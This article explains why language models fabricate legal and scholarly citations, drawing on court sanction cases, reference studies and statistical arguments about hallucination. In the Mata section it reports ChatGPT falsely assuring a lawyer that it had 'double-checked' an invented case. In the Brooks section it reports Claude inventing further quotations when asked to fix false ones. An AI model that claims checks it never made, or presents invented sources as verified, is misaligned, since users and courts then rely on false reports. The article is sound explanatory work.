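# Fabricated citations and facts in professional uses of AI: why instructions do not prevent them, and what retrieval and checking can do

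## What a fabricated citation is, and who can change the model's behaviour

Lawyers, consultants and scientists now draft documents with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The text reads well, but it sometimes contains court cases that never took place or quotations that nobody wrote. Most people call this hallucination, but fabrication is a plainer word, and it covers any output that states something false or unsupported as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Their plausibility makes them harmful in professional work, because a reader takes an exact reference as a sign that somebody looked it up.

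The best-documented examples come from law, because court filings are public, the other side has good reason to check them, and judges write down what went wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counts more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. An organisation that uses a model for such documents will often begin by telling it to cite only real sources. Whether that instruction can work depends on how the model produces a citation and who can change that process.

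### One invented case, taken apart

In the injury suit Mata v. Avianca, LoDuca (2023), in *Affirmation in Opposition*, relied on an authority that a colleague had obtained from ChatGPT:

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

The case does not exist. Three years later Elrod (2026), writing as chief judge of a federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, still used it to illustrate the problem. She pointed out that the page reference led to a different decision and that one of her colleagues was named as one of the judges.

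The case name comes first and identifies the parties. The judge in the suit checked it with the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided the case. No party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010, according to *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023).

The reporter citation comes next and gives the decision's location in print. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of the federal appeals courts; 925 is the volume, and 1339 is the page on which the decision should begin. That page exists, but it falls inside J.D. v. Azar, a decision from an appeals court in Washington, D.C., that starts on page 1291. The brackets give the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year of the decision.

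Many citations also include a pincite, the exact page or paragraph where the cited passage appears. The Varghese citation had none, but the supposed text of that case cited an older case as "516 F.3d 1237, 1254", where 1254 is the pincite.

Lawyers cite a case to support an argument, so two more parts matter although they are outside the reference: the quotation and the proposition, which is the point of law the case is meant to support. LoDuca gave a long passage in which the Eleventh Circuit supposedly explained its reasoning. The proposition was that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit for claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. The client needed it to answer Avianca's argument that the suit came too late.

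The court then ordered a copy of the decision, and the lawyers filed an excerpt with a docket number and three named judges. Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* records that the docket number belonged to George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General. The judges were real. Two of them sit on the Eleventh Circuit, and the third, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth, though Elrod notes that he sometimes sits with the Eleventh. Because the volume, page, docket number and judges all existed, anyone who checked only one of them could have been reassured.

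### The kinds of error

Varghese is the crudest kind of fabrication. To prepare a test of automatic citation checkers, Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real court filings into five kinds. Their scheme doesn't cover invented facts without citations, but these belong on any list an organisation makes for its own use.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
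| Non-existent citation | The reference matches no real case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Liu and colleagues |
| Case name mismatch | The name belongs to one real case, the reporter citation to another | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Liu and colleagues |
| Incorrect pincite | Right case, wrong page | *Benson*, 409 U.S. at 67, where the correct page is 68 | Liu and colleagues |
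| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words do not appear in the case | "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices", credited to *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* | Elrod |
| Content misrepresentation | The case is real but does not support the point | *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, cited as reversing a sanctions award that it affirmed | Elrod |
| Invented fact, no citation | A statement about the record is false | "no formal Rule 11 motion was ever served", when the opponent had served one | Elrod |

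These kinds overlap, and one citation can contain several errors. According to Castel's findings, the Varghese excerpt had most of them within a few pages. It cited a Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines at a page that belongs to Miccosukee Tribe v. United States. The real Zicherman case was decided by the Supreme Court and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay. The excerpt also attributed language to El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng that the decision does not contain. It gave the correct reference for Kaiser Steel v. W.S. Ranch, a real case, but cited it on the effect of a bankruptcy stay, which that decision never discusses.

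The wrong page number in the table is a human error from a brief that predates chatbots. Liu and colleagues found more than ten typing errors in such briefs, so a wrong page number does not prove that a model wrote the text. The error still matters because a reader who cannot find the passage cannot check it, and one federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without pincites (specific page references).

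Some misquotes are more serious than others. In the test material that Liu and colleagues built, "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions", which doesn't change the law. A misrepresentation, citing a real source for something it does not say, can reverse the meaning of the law, as in the Lewis example. It is also easier to miss than a phantom case, because anyone who looks for the source will find it. Elrod observes that AI errors in court papers are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Her court listed 16 fabricated quotations in a single reply brief, and five further misstatements of law or fact.

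One of those five was the sentence about the motion under Rule 11, the federal rule under which courts penalise baseless filings. The opponent had served its motion at least 21 days before filing it. Software that looks up citations would skip the sentence about the motion because it contains nothing to look up, and only someone with the case file could tell that it was false. A made-up figure in a consulting report poses the same difficulty.

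### Why the form is easy and the fact is hard

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model produces a reference such as 925 F.3d 1339 in the same way, a few characters at a time. No step in this process consults a law report unless someone has connected the model to a search tool.

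The probabilities come from training, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels for true and false. The model can still learn spelling and bracket matching from it because they follow consistent patterns, and errors in them disappear as models grow. But it can't reliably learn an arbitrary fact that few texts mention. OpenAI compares this to labelling pet photographs. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but however advanced it is, it will keep making mistakes if asked for each animal's birthday, because there is no pattern to find.

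A case citation combines a predictable form with an arbitrary fact. The form is nearly as regular as spelling. It has two parties' names separated by "v.", then a volume number, one of a limited set of abbreviations, a page number, and the court and year in brackets. Publishers fill a reporter's volumes in chronological order, so the volume number nearly determines the year. The invented citations in Mata fit this pattern. For eight of them, Castel identifies the real case printed at the cited location. The year is right in all eight, and the court is also right in four. But nobody could work out the parties' names from volume 925 and page 1339, because those names are as arbitrary as a birthday.

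Two of the invented citations look like altered versions of real ones. The real Zicherman decision is at 516 U.S. 217, and the invented one is at 516 F.3d 1237. The real In re BDC 56 is at 330 F.3d 111, and the invented one is at 330 B.R. 466. In both cases the volume number is the same but the reporter and page number differ. This may be chance, though it is roughly what one would expect if these cases had appeared only a few times in the training text.

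Models are more accurate on widely cited cases. The same filing cited Ashcroft v. Iqbal, a Supreme Court decision that federal briefs cite constantly. According to Castel, it was one of only two real authorities in the filing that even partly supported the point at hand. A model can produce a real citation like Iqbal and a fabricated one like Varghese by the same process, and the finished text doesn't show which is which.

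### Developer, operator and user

Three parties shape what a model does. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward in training, and sets the model's general behaviour. The operator is the organisation that builds a product or internal tool on the model. It picks the model, connects tools such as a search engine or a case-law database, and decides what happens to the output before anyone relies on it. It also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The user types the request.

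The companies' terms can be confusing because they use different words for the same role. Anthropic distinguishes itself from the "operators who build on our API" (the interface through which other software calls the model) and from end users. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, and "developers" means what Anthropic calls operators. One organisation can hold more than one role. When a law firm's staff use ChatGPT directly, the firm is only a user, and OpenAI both develops the model and acts as the operator. If the firm builds a research assistant on OpenAI's model, the firm becomes the operator and its lawyers are the users.

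Instructions from these parties can conflict, and developers publish rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, has the model obey operators and users except in certain categories of request, and gives instructions different levels of authority. The operator's system prompt outranks anything the user types, but this ranking only helps when instructions conflict, so it usually won't make a ban on invented sources more effective. The user and the operator usually both want real cases, and the *Model Spec* already states that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

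A system prompt does change the model's behaviour. One line in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, which Lawfare reproduces, is an instruction to leave out bullet points, headers and bold type if the user asks. An operator can also use the prompt to set the tone, limit the tool to employment law questions, or require the model to search the case database before it names any decision. The model can follow all of these instructions because it controls its own output and can call a search tool if the operator has connected one.

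"Cite only real cases" is a different sort of request. To follow it reliably, the model would need something to check a citation against, and the instruction does not supply that. It adds no knowledge of volume 925, and the model has no internal record of which remembered cases are genuine and which are plausible blends. At best the model has a statistical signal, since a much-cited case tends to get a higher probability than a half-remembered one. An instruction may lead it to decline more often when that signal is weak. An operator can paste the text of ten decisions into the prompt, but then the documents supply the knowledge and the instruction only tells the model to use them.

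### Ways of answering and of checking

In closed-book generation, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents and no search. The Varghese citation was produced this way. In retrieval grounding, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, software first finds relevant documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. The model still writes token by token, so it can misquote a document it has been given.

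Abstention means declining to answer, or stating that the source cannot be confirmed. OpenAI counts it as a third outcome, alongside right and wrong answers, and argues that models need not hallucinate, because they can abstain when uncertain. How well this works depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80 per cent confidence, about eighty are correct.

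Citation verification happens after the text is written. A person or program checks that each source exists, that its details and quotations are right, and that it supports the claim. Each check takes more work than the last. A database lookup would have shown in a minute that Varghese did not exist, but catching a misquote requires the full text of the decision, and catching a misrepresentation requires a person or program that can understand it. Precision and recall measure how well a checker performs. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real errors that it finds. Neither is much use alone. A program that flagged every citation in a brief would have perfect recall, but the lawyer would still have to look up every case.

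## Court sanctions and other failures: what people relied on

Several lawyers whom judges penalised for invented citations thought they had a safeguard. Some asked the model whether its cases were real, or asked it to correct its own mistakes. Others relied on other software or a colleague. American judges hold them all to the same duty to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, takes this duty from an earlier appeal. The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule for generative AI and decided that the existing rules were enough.

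### Asking the model whether its cases are real

Steven Schwartz, the colleague who found the Varghese case for LoDuca, had asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported his client's argument. Six of those it supplied did not exist. When he asked it to confirm that they were real, ChatGPT apologized for earlier confusion and claimed that, "upon double-checking", Varghese "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of American case law. Willison (2023) reconstructed these events from the court file in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*.

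Willison points out that ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything. He suggests that its training text contains many conversations in which one person asks "are you sure?" and another answers that they have checked. The reassuring reply was a likely continuation of the conversation, just as the citation had been a likely continuation of the legal argument. Schwartz took the reply as confirmation. He swore in his affidavit that ChatGPT had given its legal source and "assured the reliability of its content", and that he had never used it for legal research before.

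Schwartz and LoDuca could have checked their cases in a law library or a database, and they had two reasons to do so. Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks after the filing that they could find neither a case the brief cited nor the passage quoted from it. In April 2023, the judge ordered Schwartz and LoDuca to file copies of the cases. Instead of looking there, they filed eight attachments. The first five were scans of screenshots from ChatGPT, the program that had invented the cases, with a button from the chat window still visible.

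Willison doubted that this second filing was innocent. In May 2023 he tried to make ChatGPT write out the Varghese decision and found it surprisingly hard to do without triggering obvious warnings. When he asked for a complete summary of the case, ChatGPT sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes apologized that it could find no information. He couldn't tell whether the version Schwartz had used some months earlier behaved the same way. Whatever Schwartz intended, this small trial shows that asking ChatGPT once is a poor way to check whether a case exists, because the same question about an invented case can produce either response.

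Castel imposed a penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm in June 2023.

### Asking it to correct its own errors

In Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers, a federal suit in western Louisiana, Wilkins, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, had Claude generate a brief. A law clerk checked the draft and found that some of the quotations were hallucinations. Wilkins showed Claude the errors and relied on it to correct them. Claude made up more material instead, and Wilkins filed the second version without reading it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) takes its title from Judge Jerry Edwards's description of Claude's response.

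Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 on 18 May 2026. He praised Wilkins's candour but also held the clerk's discovery against him, because it meant he already knew of the risk from his own draft. Wilkins has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will make a final check of every citation and quotation.

The published part of the order doesn't record whether Wilkins gave Claude the decisions or only told it which quotations were wrong. If he only told it which were wrong, Claude still didn't have the correct wording and would have composed the replacements in the same way as the originals. The clerk's work also didn't cover the revised text. An organisation that lets a model revise a document after the citation check has to check the citations again.

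Lawyers have also repeated the fault after a judge pointed it out. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes an Alabama bankruptcy case, In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic, in which a lawyer from one of the largest American firms filed papers with fabricated quotations. The court noticed that the authorities she cited did not support her argument and denied the motion. Her request to reconsider contained more hallucinated citations. The court withdrew her permission to appear in the case, and her firm paid more than $55,000 of the other side's legal fees.

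### Running the draft through more software

Steven Feldman described a longer chain of checks. He represented Affable Avenue, a defendant in a trademark suit brought by the toy company Flycatcher. In June 2025 he filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist.

Feldman told Failla under oath that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with some AI functions, then used Paxton AI to check the citations, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He believed that the false citations had entered during this review and that he had mistaken them for corrections. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

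Failla accepted that the phantom cases were AI hallucinations, but she did not find the rest of Feldman's explanation credible, largely because she could not make its parts fit together. This limits what the case can show about automated review. The programs may have missed 14 phantom cases, one of the programs may have added some, or Feldman may not have run the checks he described. Failla didn't need to decide which of these happened, because even by his own account Feldman had submitted cases without reading them.

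Feldman knew he could check his citations reliably on Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but he told the judge he hadn't had time to go. Two days after Feldman filed the brief, Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors. MacMull had found at least thirteen citations to cases he could not locate and eight to real cases that did not contain the words quoted from them. Feldman asked him to "run" a new draft, which MacMull and the judge both understood as a request to check its citations. MacMull refused and reported the matter to the court.

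Feldman's next two filings contained errors that a quick search would not necessarily expose. When the court ordered him to explain himself, he compared his conduct favourably with that of the lawyers in Mata. He also attributed a quotation to the Mata decision that is not in it, and the court traced the words to an article about the case on a law firm's website. Feldman had used NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a user's own documents, to review his response.

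The other filing cited a Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C. at 908 F.3d 49, which is a page in the middle of a criminal appeal. Feldman needed a New York decision with a similar name, which he had cited in earlier papers. He defended the citation with a screenshot from Google Scholar that listed a Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist. That case is real, but it has a different volume and page number and concerns credit reporting. Feldman was satisfied that the citation existed because he had seen a similar name in a list of search results.

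On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments. She wrote that she does not oppose using AI for legal research but objected to Feldman's refusal to verify his filings. On 9 October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported him, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). She noted that he had given the lawyers who uncovered the errors the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly, Eslinger (2026) reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

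### Two prompts on the record

The cases so far omit most of the lawyers' prompts. In Lexos Media v. Overstock, a patent suit in Kansas, the judge ordered all the plaintiff's lawyers to explain their roles in two defective briefs. One of them, Sandeep Seth, copied his prompts into a sworn declaration, which is part of Cooper, Joe and colleagues' *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026).

The court had approved a definition of the patent term "cursor image", but the report by Seth's technical expert used only the first half of it, and Overstock asked the judge to exclude the report. In late June 2025 Seth explained this to ChatGPT and asked it to use case law from the Federal Circuit (the appeals court for patent cases) and the Kansas federal courts to "fashion an argument" that the report should stay. Some days later he told ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order denying Overstock's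 request, "with caselaw support". He was new to the program and thought the judge's role would help it find the best cases.

Neither prompt contains an instruction to cite only real cases. Both contain the conclusion and a request for authority to support it, and neither allows for the answer that no suitable case exists. ChatGPT produced authorities that closely fitted the argument, most of them with quotations. According to a supposed passage from the Federal Circuit decision Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan, an incorrect reading of a patent term was not, by itself, a reason to exclude an expert, which was almost exactly what Seth needed.

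In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas discussed the errors under eleven numbered headings. *Liquid Dynamics* is a real case, but it does not contain the quoted passage. In a footnote, the appeals court approved the exclusion of an expert's opinion that rested on an impermissible reading of the patent, so the decision hurt Seth's argument. *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, a supposed Kansas decision, does not exist. Its docket number belongs to a Social Security appeal over which Robinson had presided.

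Another citation resembles the altered references in Mata. The brief cited AVM Technologies v. Intel as a 2019 Federal Circuit decision at 927 F.3d 1364. The real decision is from a Delaware trial court in 2013, at 927 F. Supp. 2d 139. Only the parties and the volume number in the brief's citation are correct. In the real case, the judge excluded both experts in dispute.

One of the brief's errors was to credit a well-known passage on cross-examination to United States v. Rodriguez-Felix. The passage comes from Daubert v. Merrell Dow, the Supreme Court's leading decision on expert evidence. Robinson observed that the statement of law was correct, so a reader who knew the subject could have accepted it without noticing the wrong citation.

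Something similar seems to have happened on Seth's own side. David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full. No quotation or citation caught his attention, so he didn't look any up and relied on the lawyers he believed had written the drafts. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, had not looked at the documents before filing. Seth had meant to check the citations, but his mother and aunt were both dying in hospital at the time. He says he either believed he had already checked them or was too distracted to do so.

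Robinson found that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing the brief. Their signatures had suggested that five people vouched for it, but none of them had checked the citations. The fines ran from $1,000 to $5,000, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026). Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* lists $3,000 each for Joe and his colleague Kenneth Kula and $1,000 for Cooper, which leaves the $5,000 fine for Seth. The fifth lawyer, Michael Doell, paid nothing.

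### What these records can prove

Few files are as informative as the one in Kansas. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, a New York case, the court ordered the lawyer Tricia Lindsay to explain fully how she had drafted two memoranda that cited numerous non-existent cases. She replied by describing her "typical" process, in which she manually compares case names, docket numbers and citations with legal databases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein called it obviously false that she had done so here, since any such check would have exposed the fakes at once. He fined her $2,500 in April 2026 but never learned where the citations came from (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026).

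The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* follows a New York case through three decisions. One party's filing accidentally included the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The judge later found remnants of prompts in the same party's motions, along with hallucinated cases. This leftover text suggests that somebody had asked a model to edit a draft, but we can't tell from it what else the person asked for.

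Mata shows that a model can confirm that a case it invented is real when the user asks about it. Brooks shows that a model can produce more false quotations after a user complains about false quotations. One clear instance of each is enough to establish the narrow conclusion that neither asking the model about a case nor complaining about its false quotations is a safeguard to rely on alone.

We can't tell from court records how often these steps fail, because courts see only the failures. If ChatGPT had admitted that Varghese was invented, Schwartz would presumably have dropped it, and no judge would have written about it. Other lawyers may well have caught many invented cases by asking a second question, and they had no reason to tell anyone. The same bias applies when we use court records to judge a prompt instruction. Even if telling the model to use real sources prevented nine fabrications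 in ten, the records would include only cases where the instruction failed.

These cases also do not show whether the instruction works, because it does not appear in either of Seth's prompts or in the exchanges quoted from the other cases. To measure its effect, an organisation needs a controlled comparison that gives the same model the same questions with and without the instruction.

### How many decisions, and who gets caught

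Figures for the scale of the problem usually come from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. A French news story he links to reported 160 cases at the start of July 2025. By late January 2026 the database held 979, about six times as many. Wider use of the models must explain some of that growth, but it may also come from judges and opponents who now know what to look for, and from readers who send Charlotin cases he would otherwise have missed.

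The fifty newest decisions on the list at that point date from only two weeks, 13 to 26 January. Thirty concern people who represented themselves, eighteen concern lawyers in private or unspecified practice, one concerns a prosecutor, and one, from India, concerns a judge who used AI. Forty-three come from the United States, and the rest from Israel, Australia, Britain, India and Chile.

Severe penalties are rare among the fifty entries. Only two list a sum of money, $7,000 and $500, and the most common outcome is a warning. Flycatcher's default judgment is therefore not typical. Two entries list ChatGPT as the tool used, and the other 48 list the tool as implied or unidentified.

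Charlotin says he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and uses his judgement to add some with unconfirmed allegations of AI use. He leaves out mere allegations of hallucination and does not try to track every false citation. He counts decisions, so one dispute can appear more than once; Future Field Solutions, a Maryland case, has two entries for the same day. In a Kansas case, the court did not establish whether the brief contained a hallucination, and Charlotin relied on his own citation checker, PelAIkan, which found at least two. He offers demonstrations of PelAIkan to interested readers, so he has a business interest in the subject as well as a scholarly one.

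The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many court papers people now write with AI, so the 979 decisions could come from a small fraction of those papers or a worrying one. The database also omits false citations that no one noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention. It is enough to establish that the problem is common and international, but not to estimate the probability that a given brief cites a nonexistent case.

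Pfefferkorn (2025), of Stanford, used the same database in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to find out which lawyers get caught. She downloaded the American cases on 9 October 2025, set aside 160 that involved people without a lawyer, and read the court orders in the remaining 114. She looked up the size of every firm involved, or sometimes inferred it when a lawyer had no website. Some cases involved several firms, so her sample came to 129 firms and public offices.

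Half of them, 65, were lawyers practising alone, and another 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Together these small practices made up 90 per cent. Two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56 per cent of the cases and the defence in 31 per cent; the rest were bankruptcy, family and similar matters. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family-court lawyer whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days.

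The 90 per cent figure does not by itself show that small firms are careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices but gives no figure for their share of all court filings, so 90 per cent might be far above what chance would produce or not much above it. She does give reasons to expect a real difference. Such lawyers have heavy caseloads and little support, and AI tools appear to promise relief from both. The individual cases fit her explanation. In May 2026 a partner at Binnall Law Group blamed "tight time constraints" for a motion drafted with Claude that contained phantom quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). In the South Carolina bankruptcy case In re Richburg, a solo practitioner with forty years' experience was hurrying to draft a motion over a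 weekend when he asked Microsoft Copilot for supporting cases, the National Law Review reports.

The AI tool is known in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI products in six, Claude in five and Lexis's AI products in three. ChatGPT may appear most often because so many lawyers use it. The Westlaw and Lexis cases are more informative because lawyers filed errors even when using tools from companies that sell access to real case law.

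### Consulting reports and scientific papers

Litigation is unusual in that the opponent has a motive to look up every case. A consulting report often has no such reader before it is published. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a report to the federal government, after an academic outside the project noticed that the published report cited works that do not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

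Science, unlike courts and consultancies, has a large body of references that software can compare with indexes of published work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them posted from 2020 onwards. Three of their four sources are archives of preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers sampled 10 per cent of its recent papers.

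The only error they looked for was a title that doesn't exist. Their software first searched for each title in two scholarly indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1 per cent. They then used a language model to remove entries that were probably not academic works, such as news stories, and to extract garbled titles again, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 per cent. Finally, they removed more false alarms by searching Google Scholar.

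A title missing from an index doesn't prove fabrication, since authors made mistakes before chatbots and no index is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as the ordinary error rate. It was fairly stable until late 2022. They count only the excess above that rate as hallucinated. The method gives an estimate for a whole archive but can't show whether any single reference was fabricated.

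| Archive | Papers examined | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Rise in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in papers with half or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
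| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

By this measure, roughly one reference in fifty on SSRN was invented, and about one in 370 in the journal articles. Science produces so many references that even low rates yield large totals. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across the four archives in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. They consider this a lower bound because their software doesn't detect wrong details attached to a real title. It also doesn't test whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for, so the count excludes the misrepresentations that trouble judges.

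The data in the last two columns of the table fit a pattern in which many papers each contain one or a few phantom references among genuine ones, rather than one in which a few reckless authors generate whole papers full of phantoms. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models supply a mixture of real and invented works and that authors accept some of them without checking each one. A reviewer who tests three references from such a list will probably find that all three exist, so the invented ones can survive review.

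The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly strong. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers think the delay may reflect the later arrival of AI search and research assistants. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also tend to have more unmatched references (correlation 0.44), and the link holds for individual papers. Some other difference between fields could still explain part of the link.

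Like Pfefferkorn's lawyers, the authors most affected tend to work with less help. Hallucination rates fall sharply as the number of authors on a paper grows. The last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62 per cent fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers, and on SSRN the gap was 73 per cent. Inexperience may itself matter, because a researcher who knows the literature is more likely to notice a fabricated title.

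Existing checks stopped only a minority of these references. ArXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't systematically audit reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected had a hallucination rate 4.5 times that of the ones they accepted, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of the non-existent references got past them. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained after editing and peer review.

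## Why "only cite real sources" is an instruction the model cannot reliably follow

An instruction to cite only real sources gives the model nothing to check a citation against. The case against relying on it has four steps:

1. To obey, the model has to separate references that exist from references that merely look right, and it has to do this as it writes.
2. In closed-book generation its only evidence is its own memory, meaning whatever training has left in the numbers that make up the model.
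3. Where the training text mentioned a source rarely or never, that memory is too thin to tell the true reference from an invented one.
4. The model will therefore write some invented references even when it follows the instruction as closely as it can.

A model that cannot tell real references from invented ones could still obey the instruction by citing nothing. Nobody would pay for that tool, so in practice following the instruction means citing what the model can recall and leaving out the rest. The claim that true and invented references look alike to a model when its memory is thin needs the most evidence, because the model might have some internal sign that it is guessing.

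OpenAI's paper opens with a small trial of a similar instruction. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Three attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that "if you know" may not stop a model from guessing. The different dates suggest that the model had no date to recall, but a user who asked only once wouldn't see the inconsistency.

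The researchers also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The dissertation is actually titled *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and Kalai completed it at the same university in 2001. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave another and placed it at MIT in 2007. ChatGPT's answer is close enough that someone who knew Kalai's field might well accept it.

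### What the statistics of training imply

OpenAI's statistical account starts with an unrealistically good case, in which the training text contains no false statements. Even then, pretraining produces a model that makes up false statements. The proof connects writing with the simpler task of labeling a finished statement valid or invalid.

Any language model can do this labelling, because it gives every statement a probability. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Then test the labels on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half of it false statements picked at random. For a model fresh from pretraining, the researchers prove that

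rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of wrong labels − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many wrong answers for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is also small after pretraining.

The two ways of getting a label wrong show why. Suppose the model labels a tenth of all false statements valid. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them more than a tenth of the time. Now suppose it labels true statements invalid because it gives them very little probability. A calibrated model still has to put about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True statements can account for only a little of that, so most of it goes to false ones.

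If the labels for some kind of statement are no more accurate than a coin toss, the formula gives an error rate close to 100 per cent when the model writes such statements. Birthdays missing from the training text come near this extreme, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

How often a model meets such gaps depends on how many facts its training text left out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, linked this to an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. In this method, the share of a sample made up of facts that appear exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next fact will be one the sample doesn't contain.

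For example, suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and that 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The share of one-off facts is 20 per cent. By Turing's estimate, about a fifth of further questions about birthdays will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. OpenAI's version of the bound allows for chance and for lucky guesses. With N training statements, it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

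error rate ≥ one-off share − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here that gives 0.20 − 2/364 − 145.5/10,000 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ, so a calibrated model should get at least about 18 per cent of birthday questions wrong. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this limit. With these numbers, its error rate would be at most about 20 per cent. The allowance for chance matters more when there is less text. With only a million birthday statements in the training text and the same share of one-off facts, the guaranteed minimum would fall below 8 per cent.

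δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by rescaling its probabilities. In the example, a model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" about people it had never seen. Because the training text gave a date in those cases, δ would rise to about 0.20 and the guaranteed minimum error rate would drop to zero. A model that has learned to abstain can therefore avoid the errors that the bound guarantees for a model that imitates its training text.

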